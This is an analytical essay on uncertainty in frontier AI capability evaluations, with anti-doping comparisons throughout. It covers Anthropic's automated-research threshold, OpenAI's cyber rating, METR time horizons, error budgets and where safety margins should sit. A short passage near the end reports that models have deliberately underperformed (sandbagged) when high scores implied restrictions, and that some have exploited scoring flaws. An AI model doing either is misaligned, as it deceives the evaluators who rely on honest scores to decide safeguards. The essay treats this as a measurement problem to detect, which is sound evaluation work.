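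In the public version of its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate was just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company also found it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR used numbers in the private version to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 for one leading indicator. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

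METR also spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October, interviewing about fifteen staff and studying internal data. The main published evidence is scores on an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that these scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

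An anti-doping laboratory with a threshold of 2 would report 1.9 as negative without needing a guard band. But the interval around this estimate is too wide to support a confident negative. If all values were equally likely beforehand, there is roughly a 40% chance that the true factor is 2 or more. The choice of analysis matters more than this statistical error, because it can move the estimate from almost no acceleration to nearly three times the old pace.

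The estimate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an earlier estimate of about 1.7 rose to 1.9 when recent internal models were added. Someone looking only at released models could argue that the pace had hardly changed apart from one jump. Outsiders therefore lack the data points that most affect the estimate.

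METR's baseline also differs slightly from the policy's, which is the fastest rate achieved without significant help from AI over at least three generations of models. AI may already have been helping by 2025, which would make METR's baseline too fast and its ratio too low. A period of faster progress before 2024 would have the opposite effect.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is now 1.9 times the old rate, as estimated, AI contributes 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and progress without the other factors would be about 1.7 times the old rate. The threshold does not require AI to cause the whole doubling, so METR's guess would satisfy the condition on causes if the doubling were real. METR's overall judgement was that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, and that a true figure near 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising.

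Anthropic announced its own judgement about the threshold in its filings for a stock-market listing. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how the wording changed. In an amendment in early November, the company said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a report dated 9 November that accompanied the new model, said that Anthropic did not consider this model to have met it, "though this assessment is uncertain". In a second amendment on 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It added that the decision was not based on what it had observed from current models.

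Zinner points out that both November statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. The word "expect" in the policy allows for this, and it also lets a company act before the evidence is complete, which is sensible if the danger could grow quickly. But a forecast is harder to check than a measurement. An athlete can have a second bottle of the same urine analysed, whereas anyone who doubts Anthropic's forecast has to wait for models that do not exist yet. Cotra, working from METR's published report, thought the company had already crossed the threshold, judging by the progress observed so far.

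Anthropic does not have to stop when a model meets the threshold. Under its policy, its plans for this level include research into much stronger security and comprehensive logs of its AI development. The policy separately recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic does not promise to follow these if other companies don't. The clearest new requirement is that outside reviewers examine any risk report with significant redactions.

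In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, Mowshowitz expected that if a model crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, its developer would change the threshold or find some other way to ignore it. Anthropic's November announcement counts only partly against that prediction, because the company had narrowed the definition in July. Anthropic also had a reason to be open that has little to do with safety policy, since companies can be sued for misleading investors before selling them shares.

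### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI's decision on cybersecurity relied more on what its models could already do. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, said that the company could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It cited several days of internal evaluations and expert assessments. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the threshold. The company later rated both GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, Critical.

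The timing mattered because OpenAI may not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks of deployment, and a Critical model also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published independent evidence on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising attacks. This one represented a company with hardened defences, and its designers had not planted a way in. Both models took over the network without human help in every run they completed, and did original security research along the way. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

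The institute considers that the result supports the Critical rating. The result fits the part of OpenAI's definition about attacks on hardened targets well, but it is weaker evidence for the other part, which requires success against many real systems. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, which is appropriate for a test of capability because safeguards restrict what a model will do for its users, not what it is able to do. The task was easier because nobody was actively defending the network and because a mistake in the setup gave the models more access at the start than intended. Even so, success in every completed run is unlikely to be due to luck, and such a result is much easier to interpret than an acceleration of 1.9 against a threshold of 2.

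### A weapon nobody can test

In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher weapons threshold. It already treated an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as having reached the lower threshold.

Evaluators cannot test the higher threshold directly, because that would mean letting a team develop a new weapon of mass destruction with the model's help. They have to set tasks that resemble parts of the work and ask experts how much the results imply about the whole. A good score on one part shows little if the team would fail at another. A model may also score poorly only because the evaluators did not elicit its full capability.

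Mowshowitz agreed with the verdict in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened. That doubt seems justified when a threshold depends on a chain of skills. A model that can do everything except one essential step is of limited use to the team, but the next model may be able to do that step, so the verdict on Mythos 5.2 may well be right and still give little assurance about its successor.

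### Who decides, and who may check

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision on a risk report. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company's public mission. The board and the trust must approve the report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are already adding similar risks. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides, with oversight by a board committee. At Google DeepMind, the company's own governance bodies decide.

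In sport, a laboratory independent of the athlete measures the sample, a separate organisation brings the case, and a tribunal can overturn the result. An AI developer does most of all three jobs itself. Like an athlete, it has a financial interest in the outcome, but it does not always benefit from a negative result, because announcing that its models are dangerously capable may impress investors.

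Outside review is the main check on the developer. Anthropic must obtain a review if a risk report leaves out important information and covers a model above the threshold for automated research. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and the trust must approve the choice of reviewers. They receive the report with almost nothing removed and have 30 days to comment in public. They can criticise the company freely but may not disclose its confidential information.

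In the reviews so far, what METR could publish depended on the terms of the review. Anthropic could veto publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it removed nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the redactions and describe the missing evidence in general terms. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, but that companies give it access to their models. Readers therefore have some reason to trust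 METR's conclusion, but they cannot reproduce the reasoning behind it.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act as laws that draw on these policies. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but lets each define its own thresholds. A regulator can therefore punish a company for ignoring its framework but not for choosing a vague threshold, which gives some protection against companies quietly abandoning their promises.

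None of the three developers' policies sets an error rate. Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends on words such as "plausible" and "likely", and OpenAI acted in August because it could not rule out a capability, but neither company gives a probability for these expressions. The 30% limit in the EU guidelines applies to error in counting operations, and there is no equivalent limit for judging what a model can do. In the first week of November, Cotra concluded that Anthropic had crossed its research threshold while Anthropic said it might do so soon, and the policy did not specify how sure either had to be.

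## How uncertain are AI evaluation scores?

An evaluator can estimate the error in a test score much as a laboratory estimates the error in a concentration, by listing the sources of error, assigning a standard deviation to each and combining them. For an AI model, the sources include the choice of tasks, similarities between tasks, chance variation between runs, the grader and the test setup. Elicitation is also a source, but weak elicitation can only lower a score, so it does not fit the usual formula for combining errors.

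Suppose a policy applies to any model that can solve more than 50% of a large pool of tasks, and an evaluator tests a model on 300 of them. If the margin for uncertainty is added above the 50% threshold, as in anti-doping, WADA's formula gives the decision limit.

### Three hundred independent tasks

In 2024, most published test scores came without any estimate of error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out how to calculate one with methods that other sciences already used. He treats the tasks in a test as a random sample from a much larger set, so the score is an estimate of how the model would do on the whole set. If each task is either a pass or a fail, the standard error of the score is

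SE = √[p × (1 − p) / n]

where p is the pass rate and n the number of tasks. The standard error is the standard deviation that the score would have if the evaluator kept repeating the test with new samples of tasks. For a model at the threshold, p is 0.5, and 300 tasks give a standard error of 2.9 percentage points. Multiplying this by 1.645 gives a guard band of 4.7 points. The decision limit is therefore 54.7%, and a model has to solve at least 165 of the 300 tasks to exceed it.

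The formula works badly for small tests. If a model solves all 20 tasks in a test, its measured pass rate is 100% and the formula gives a standard error of zero. But a model with a true pass rate of 86% would also solve all 20 about 5% of the time. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) cites Bowyer and colleagues, who showed in 2025 that intervals of this kind fail on small benchmarks, and newer work that uses Bayesian estimates instead. The problem is worst for long, expensive tasks, because evaluators can afford only a few of them.

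### Tasks that resemble each other

Evaluators often write tasks in groups, such as several questions about one text or several faults in one program. A model that solves one task in a group will probably solve the others, so 300 such tasks contain less information than 300 unrelated ones. If every family has m tasks and the results within a family have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the score grows by a factor of

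1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 60 families of five tasks and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3. The standard error rises from 2.9 to 5.0 points, the same as for a test with 100 independent tasks, and the decision limit rises to 58.2%.

A correlation of 0.5 is high but not unrealistic. Miller compared the standard errors with and without this correction on three well-known tests. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the corrected standard error was three times as large, which implies a correlation of about 0.5. On MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, it was 1.9 times as large, implying a correlation of about 0.3. The correction made little difference on RACE-H, a reading test. With a correlation of 0.3, the limit in the example would be 57.0%.

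An evaluator does not have to guess the correlation, because Miller's formula takes it from the results themselves:

SE_clustered = √[SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)]

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different tasks from the same family, s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over all such pairs, counting each pair in both orders. When two related tasks both score above average, or both below, the product of their deviations from the average is positive and the standard error grows. Miller concluded that Meta's report on its Llama 3 models had probably made the confidence intervals for reading tests too narrow by ignoring this correlation between related tasks.

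### Running the same tasks again

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. An evaluator can average over several runs, but this reduces only part of the variance:

Var(score) = [Var(x) + σ² / K] / n

In this formula, x is the model's long-run pass rate on a given task, σ² is the average variance between runs of the same task, and K is the number of runs. More runs shrink the second term. The first term comes from some tasks being harder than others, and only more tasks can shrink its contribution to the uncertainty.

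In Miller's example, the pass rates on individual tasks are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the variance between tasks, Var(x), is 1/12 and the average variance between runs of the same task, σ², is 1/6. With 300 independent tasks, the standard error is 2.9 percentage points with one run per task and 2.0 with four, and more runs cannot reduce it below 1.7.

Repeating each task reduces uncertainty less for real models, because they tend to solve a given task almost always or almost never. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert 90 minutes to three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* measured the correlation between runs of the same task on a coding benchmark at 0.59 to 0.95, depending on the model.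 At those correlations, unlimited runs of each task would lower the standard error for 300 tasks from 2.9 points to between 2.2 and 2.8.

Counting each run as a new task is a mistake. Six runs of 300 tasks give 1,800 results, and treating them all as independent would give a standard error of 1.2 points and a limit of 51.9%. Similarly, three portions of urine from one batch should not be treated as three independent samples.

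Miller also warns against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. At a temperature of zero, a model will always get a true-or-false question right if it used to do so 60% of the time, and always get it wrong if it used to be right 40% of the time. This removes the variation between runs, but it increases the differences between questions and can change the average score. If the model's pass rates across questions were spread evenly from one third to 1, its expected score would rise from 67% to 75% even though the model itself hadn't changed.

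When a decision depends on whether a new model is better than an old one, an evaluator can measure the difference more precisely, without adding tasks, by giving both models the same tasks and comparing their results task by task. Suppose each model solves about half of 300 independent tasks. Treating the two scores as unrelated gives a standard error of 4.1 percentage points for the difference between them. If the models' scores on individual tasks have a correlation of 0.5, the task-by-task comparison lowers the standard error to 2.9 points.

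### Solving a task once, or every time

A pass rate measures average performance, which may not be what a policy means by what a model "can" do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, in groups of four related versions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to succeed consistently over repeated tries and related versions, their average fell to 85.8%. When one success in a group was enough, all five scored 100%.

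These figures are all correct, but they measure different things, and with a threshold of 90% the choice between them would determine whether the model crosses it. An attacker who can try again, and who can tell when an attempt has worked, needs only one success. If a model succeeds in 5% of attempts, 20 independent attempts will produce at least one success 64% of the time. For work that a model does without anyone checking it, the figure for consistent success is more relevant. WADA similarly has to choose whether to count a drug's bound form, and it does so before any laboratory tests a sample.

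### Graders

Computers can check many answers, but a person or another AI model has to judge the rest, and people often disagree in their judgments. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people graded the same 168 images, and pairs of graders gave identical grades only 58% of the time on average. Their average grades ranged from 0.82 for the strictest grader to 1.26 for the most lenient. An AI grader agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with one another.

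*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) reports much the same for written work. It measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was between 0.60 and 0.70 for the AI grader and each of three people, and 0.62 among the three people. Agreement varied a lot across the qualities being judged, and for two of them it was too low for the paper to rely on the numbers.

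Human raters sometimes agree closely. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 AI answers, and their ratings had an average correlation of 0.967. Any large gap between their ratings and an AI grader's would therefore be mainly the AI grader's error.

For a pass-or-fail score, a grader's random mistakes need no separate entry in the budget, because the formula for the standard error already covers all the scatter in the results. Strictness does need one. If a grader fails a share a of the correct answers and passes a share b of the wrong ones, the expected score is

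p × (1 − a) + (1 − p) × b

A grader that fails 10% of correct answers and passes 4% of wrong ones would give a model at the 50% threshold an expected score of 47%. Grading everything a second time would not reveal this error because, as *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) points out in a study of handwritten exams, a grading model can be wrong in the same way every time. An evaluator can detect the error only by giving the grader answers that experts have already marked, much as a chemist runs a control sample of known concentration.

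### The test setup

A model takes a test through software that passes it the task, stores its notes and runs its tools. This software can be the largest source of uncertainty in the score. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. GPT-6 Astra's best score on it was 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

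The standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard setup, depending on how much reasoning ARC Prize allowed, and was never below 96.7% with the adapted one.

ARC Prize publishes results from both a standard setup, which compares all models under the same minimal conditions, and an adapted one, which measures how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. For a capability threshold, the adapted score is usually the better guide, since someone who wants to misuse a model will use whatever features are available.

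Smaller differences between setups, such as hardware or software versions, behave more like random error. *InfiCoEvalChain* (2026) divides the variance of a score into the average variance between runs on a single configuration and the variance between the average scores on different configurations. Repeating the test on one configuration reduces only the first part. To estimate the second, evaluators have to test several configurations, just as WADA compares laboratories to find biases that no laboratory can detect from its own results.

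Suppose that reasonable setups differ by a standard deviation of 5 points. This is an assumption for the example, not a measured value. Adding it to the 5.0 points from the tasks gives

u_c = √(5.0² + 5.0²) = 7.1 points

and a decision limit of 61.6%. The full budget for a 50% threshold and 300 tasks then looks like this:

| Errors included | Standard uncertainty (points) | Decision limit | Tasks a model must solve |
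|---|---|---|---|
| Independent tasks only | 2.9 | 54.7% | 165 |
| 60 families of five, correlation 0.5 | 5.0 | 58.2% | 175 |
| The same, plus a 5-point spread between setups | 7.1 | 61.6% | 185 |

The last limit would miss many models that are over the threshold. A model with a true pass rate of 60% would score above it only about 41% of the time, and a model would need a true pass rate of about 73% to have a 95% chance of being detected. Writing more tasks would not help much, because scores would still vary between setups. The limit would be 60.1% with 600 tasks in 120 families, and 58.2% with an unlimited number.

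Treating a gap like the one on ARC-AGI-3 this way would be absurd. Two scores of 62.7% and 99.9% have a standard deviation of 26 points, which would put the decision limit at 94%. A difference that large has a known cause, so the evaluator should choose the setup before the test instead of widening the margin to cover both.

### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon estimates provide an example of an uncertainty budget for an influential AI measurement. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, where length is the time a human expert needs. METR has models attempt about 230 tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve relating the chance of success to task length. The curve falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones, and the horizon is the task length at which it crosses 50%.

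The intervals around METR's time-horizon estimates are very wide. METR (2026) estimated 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. She explains that METR had nearly run out of tasks hard enough to test the model. If a policy had set a threshold of 8 hours, the 12-hour estimate would not have shown with one-sided 95% confidence that Opus 4.6 was above it. The lower bound would have been about 6 hours, assuming that errors are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale.

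METR calculates these intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap. It draws task families at random from the roughly 80 in the suite, allowing repeats, then draws tasks within those families and runs within those tasks. It fits the curve to the resampled data and repeats this many times. The spread of the resulting horizons gives the interval, which therefore accounts for related tasks and variation between runs.

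It leaves out several other errors. METR (2026) estimated their size in March, and most of them raised the results for the best models.

| Source of error | Effect on the 50% time horizon | In the published interval? |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | Often a factor of 2 in either direction | Yes |
| Shape of the fitted curve | Other reasonable curves lower recent models by up to 35% | No |
| Noise in the human completion times | Correcting it might lower the best models by about 30%, but anything from 0 to 60% is possible | No |
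| Including publicly available tasks | Leaving them out lowers Opus 4.6 by 40% and changes most models little | No |

A model's estimated time horizon can fall when its results improve. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because a few failures on easy tasks had been flattening the curve and pushing the 50% point outward. METR found that reasonable alternative methods generally gave estimates within the published interval, but this reflects the width of the interval as much as the soundness of the method.

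Changing the tasks has a similar effect. When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% (METR, 2026), even though the old and new suites shared many tasks.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalyzed the same data for 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. They found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. A model whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons have grown tenfold. A 10-minute threshold would be a poor choice because a slight error in measuring a model's ability would become a large error in its horizon.

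METR had no valid human times for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's value instead. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), published on 29 November, found that random uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by only 14%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The rate at which horizons double hardly changed in any version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies all horizons by the same amount does not affect their growth rate. A threshold defined by a rate of progress is therefore easier to measure with this method than one defined by a level.

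The best models have since exceeded what the suite can measure. In May 2026, METR warned that its figures above 16 hours are unreliable. That November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described the capabilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure".

### A trial that found no significant difference

Developers sometimes need evidence that a model lacks a capability, but failing to find it is weaker evidence than it may seem. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran an eight-week trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned each person to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025. The main outcome was completing three tasks that stand in for the core steps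 of producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed all three, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. The difference was far from statistically significant. But the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. If a policy had set its threshold at a doubling, the developer could not have determined from this trial which side of the threshold the models were on.

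The trial was large enough for the success rates Hong and colleagues expected, about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks proved much harder. At the observed rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the share of people finishing from 6.6% to about 12%. Excluding a doubling with one-sided 95% confidence would take roughly 180 people in each group, and that would be enough only if both groups did equally well.

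Other results from the trial suggest that AI may have helped. People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, and 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without it. An analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants may also have used the models poorly. They had four hours of training, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image to it. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

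Results on computer-based tasks were very different. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes them as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds, and accuracy itself rose about 3.5-fold. The two studies don't contradict each other, because answering questions and handling cells are different skills. The laboratory trial was too small to show how far the first skill carries over to the second.

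### Errors that more runs cannot remove

The random error in a score shrinks as the evaluator adds tasks or runs. A bias shifts every result in the same direction, as when a laboratory's reference solution is weaker than labeled, so adding runs only narrows the interval around the wrong value.

Weak elicitation is the best documented bias in AI testing. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did surprisingly badly with the official setup. The score tripled when OpenAI switched on two features, one that retains the model's earlier reasoning and one that condenses long conversations. The model then solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. Repeating the test with the official setup, however many times, would still have led testers to badly underestimate the model.

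The usual formula works badly for this kind of error. Suppose a model scores 56% on the 300 related tasks, and the evaluator believes that better elicitation would add about 5 points. If the evaluator enters those 5 points in the uncertainty budget as random error, the decision limit rises from 58.2% to 61.6%. This makes it harder to find the model over the threshold, even though the evaluator suspects the score is too low. The evaluator should instead correct the score to 61% and add only the uncertainty of the correction to the budget. If that uncertainty is 3 points, the limit is 59.6%, and the model exceeds it. It would be better still to improve the elicitation and run the test again.

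Before the main test, METR tries out different software and settings on a small separate set of tasks and fixes failures that have nothing to do with the model's ability. It then runs the full set, with six attempts at each task. Keeping the two sets apart avoids biasing the score upward, because an evaluator who tried many setups on the test itself and reported the best result would partly be selecting for luck.

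Test material in the training data raises scores. If a model had seen the answers to 30 of the 300 tasks and could really solve half of the rest, its expected score would be 55%, just enough to exceed the simplest of the three limits. Evaluators try to prevent this by keeping tasks private, as METR does with about 85% of its suite, but a suspicious result can still be hard to interpret. The horizon of Opus 4.6 dropped from about 12 hours to just over 7 when the public tasks were excluded. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. Nearly all of the drop came from a few machine-learning problems, and the model also does well on similar problems elsewhere, so METR thinks the scores are genuine.

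A model can also earn points without doing the task, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. METR uses AI models and keyword searches to look for such cases in its runs, and several people then review the suspicious ones and correct the scores.

The hardest bias to measure comes from models that behave differently because they are being tested. Evaluators have found that recent models often recognise test scenarios, and some say so in their written reasoning. In experiments, some models have deliberately scored lower when the material they were given implied that a high score would lead to restrictions. A model that could solve 65% of the tasks but deliberately failed one in five of those would score 52%, below every limit in the table, and its results would be no more scattered than an honest model's.

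A laboratory can measure its bias by testing urine samples that contain a known concentration of a drug, but AI evaluators have no model whose true ability they know. The nearest substitute is to train a model to underperform on a skill it has already demonstrated, then check whether the usual tests and some extra training recover its earlier performance. If they do, the evaluators can detect that kind of underperformance, but they might still miss a model that had learned to underperform in some other way.

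## Should the margin for AI models lie above the threshold or below it?

Whether the margin lies above or below the threshold matters more than its exact width. With the full error budget of 7.1 points for the 300-task test, a developer has to act once a model scores about 62% if the margin lies above the 50% threshold, or about 38% if it lies below. Lowering the confidence from 95% to 90% would move either limit by less than 3 points.

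In sport the margin lies above the threshold to protect the accused athlete, which suits a decision to punish someone for a breach. A margin below the threshold protects the people whom a dangerous model could harm, which suits a duty to add safeguards. The two margins can coexist, so a score of 55% may be a good reason to restrict a model but not to fine the company that built it.

### The case for a margin above the threshold

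Suppose a law fines developers for releasing a model over the threshold without the required safeguards. A developer whose model can really solve 48% of the tasks has obeyed that law, even if a lucky choice of tasks produces a score of 55%. The regulator chose the threshold and the test, so it should bear the risk that the test is wrong. CAS took a similar view when it made the ski federation prove that the limits used against Veerpalu were sound.

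A mistaken finding can harm a developer and its users even if nobody is fined. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a Critical finding halts further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the safeguards on the company's first Critical model may slow or stop users' legitimate work, including defensive security work.

None of the three developers' policies puts a margin above a capability threshold. Bodies that can punish use such margins, as WADA does and as the European Commission did when it set error rates for drug residues. Courts could still apply one to AI. If California accused a developer of breaking SB 53 by ignoring a threshold in its own safety framework, a judge would have to decide how sure the state must be that the model had exceeded the threshold.

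### The case for a margin below the threshold

A developer can lift a safeguard that proves unnecessary, but nobody can undo an attack with a biological weapon. Anthropic relied on this difference in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections before deciding whether the model needed them. It said it might remove or adjust them if it concluded that the model was below the threshold. It aimed its filters at a narrow class of requests about weapons, and its tests suggested that the filtering would add only moderate computing costs.

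Several errors in AI testing also make a model look less capable than it is. Weak elicitation and deliberate underperformance both lower its score, although leaked answers raise it. In October 2024, after a year under its first safety policy, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model try several times and keeping the best answer. For models that may underperform on purpose, OpenAI's framework calls for elicitation that overcomes the problem, or else a conservative upper bound on the score the model would get if it tried.

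A margin below the threshold also gives developers a reason to test carefully, because a noisier test lowers the limit and forces them to act sooner. If the only error were the sampling error of 300 independent tasks, the limit would be 45% instead of 38%. With a margin above the threshold, a noisier test raises the score that a model can reach without consequences. WADA caps laboratories' uncertainty, which prevents them from exploiting this. Without a cap, an AI developer that ran its own tests would benefit from testing less carefully.

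### Buffers and early warnings in developers' policies

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, expressed the margin in effective compute, which combines the computation used for training with improvements in method. A model had to be far enough below a threshold that a sixfold increase in effective compute would not make it cross. A year later, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this margin, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. It dropped the figure and asked for informal estimates of how further scaling would affect a model's results. According to the policy's changelog, a precise margin was still an aspiration because the science of evaluations was not mature enough to support one.

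A buffer measured in compute also gives less warning as progress speeds up. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in the example in Anthropic's current policy, a sixfold buffer lasts about ten months. At double that pace, or 81-fold a year, the same buffer lasts about five months.

From October 2024, Anthropic instead required a model to be "sufficiently far" from a threshold. This put the margin below the threshold, to protect the public, but the policy did not specify the distance. The version in force since July 2026 relies on risk reports, in which the company argues its case for each threshold. Some of the margin remains in the wording of the thresholds. The threshold for sabotage applies once it is plausible that a model could carry it out, and expected progress can be enough to meet the threshold for automated research. Anthropic adds that earlier or more easily measured research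 thresholds with milder safeguards may be sensible, but the policy does not set any.

Google has the most explicit margin of the three. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, provides for alert thresholds below its critical capability levels. An alert should go off if a model might reach a critical level before Google's next full assessment. Google then examines how close the model is to that level and draws up a response plan, which in most cases centres on safeguards.

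An alert threshold has to allow for growth as well as for measurement error, which a doping limit does not. Suppose a developer expects scores on the 300-task test to rise by 10 points before the next assessment, and this forecast has a standard deviation of 5 points. Combining that with the 7.1 points of measurement error gives an uncertainty of 8.7 points. The alert threshold is then

50 − 10 − 1.645 × 8.7 ≈ 26%

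which is 12 points lower than the limit that allows for measurement error alone.

Google may base an alert on test results, expert judgement or other information, so its buffer need not be a number. If a model triggers an alert but still seems distant from the critical level, and Google considers the risk acceptable, it may also change the alert threshold. That makes sense when a test has become too easy to be informative. But a company could also change the threshold to avoid an inconvenient warning, and outsiders could tell the difference only if it published each change with the reason.

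The same edition introduces tracked capability levels, which are lower thresholds for risks that are significant but less severe. Each level has its own harm and safeguards, and Google needs early-warning tests for these levels too, so they differ from margins despite the resemblance. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are not yet among the most advanced, also works in steps, starting with cheap preliminary tests and placing "pre-hazard" thresholds ahead of the thresholds for hazardous capabilities.

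### Weighing the two mistakes

Both margins follow from one rule. Let p be the probability, given all the evidence, that a model is over the threshold. Let C_false be the cost of acting on a model that is under it, and C_miss the cost of failing to act on a model that is over it. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Acting is therefore cheaper when

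p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If all true pass rates were equally likely before the test, the probability that a model is over the 50% threshold is Φ[(score − 50) / 7.1]. For several ratios of the two costs, the table gives the score at which a developer should act.

| Cost of acting needlessly : cost of a miss | Act if the probability exceeds | Act from a score of about |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 99 | 1% | 34% |
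| 1 : 19 | 5% | 38% |
| 1 : 4 | 20% | 44% |
| 1 : 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 : 1 | 80% | 56% |
| 19 : 1 | 95% | 62% |

By this rule, WADA's 95% amounts to treating a false report as 19 times as bad as a missed case. Rounding raises the ratio further. For salbutamol, it puts the limit two standard deviations above the threshold, a ratio of about 43 to 1.

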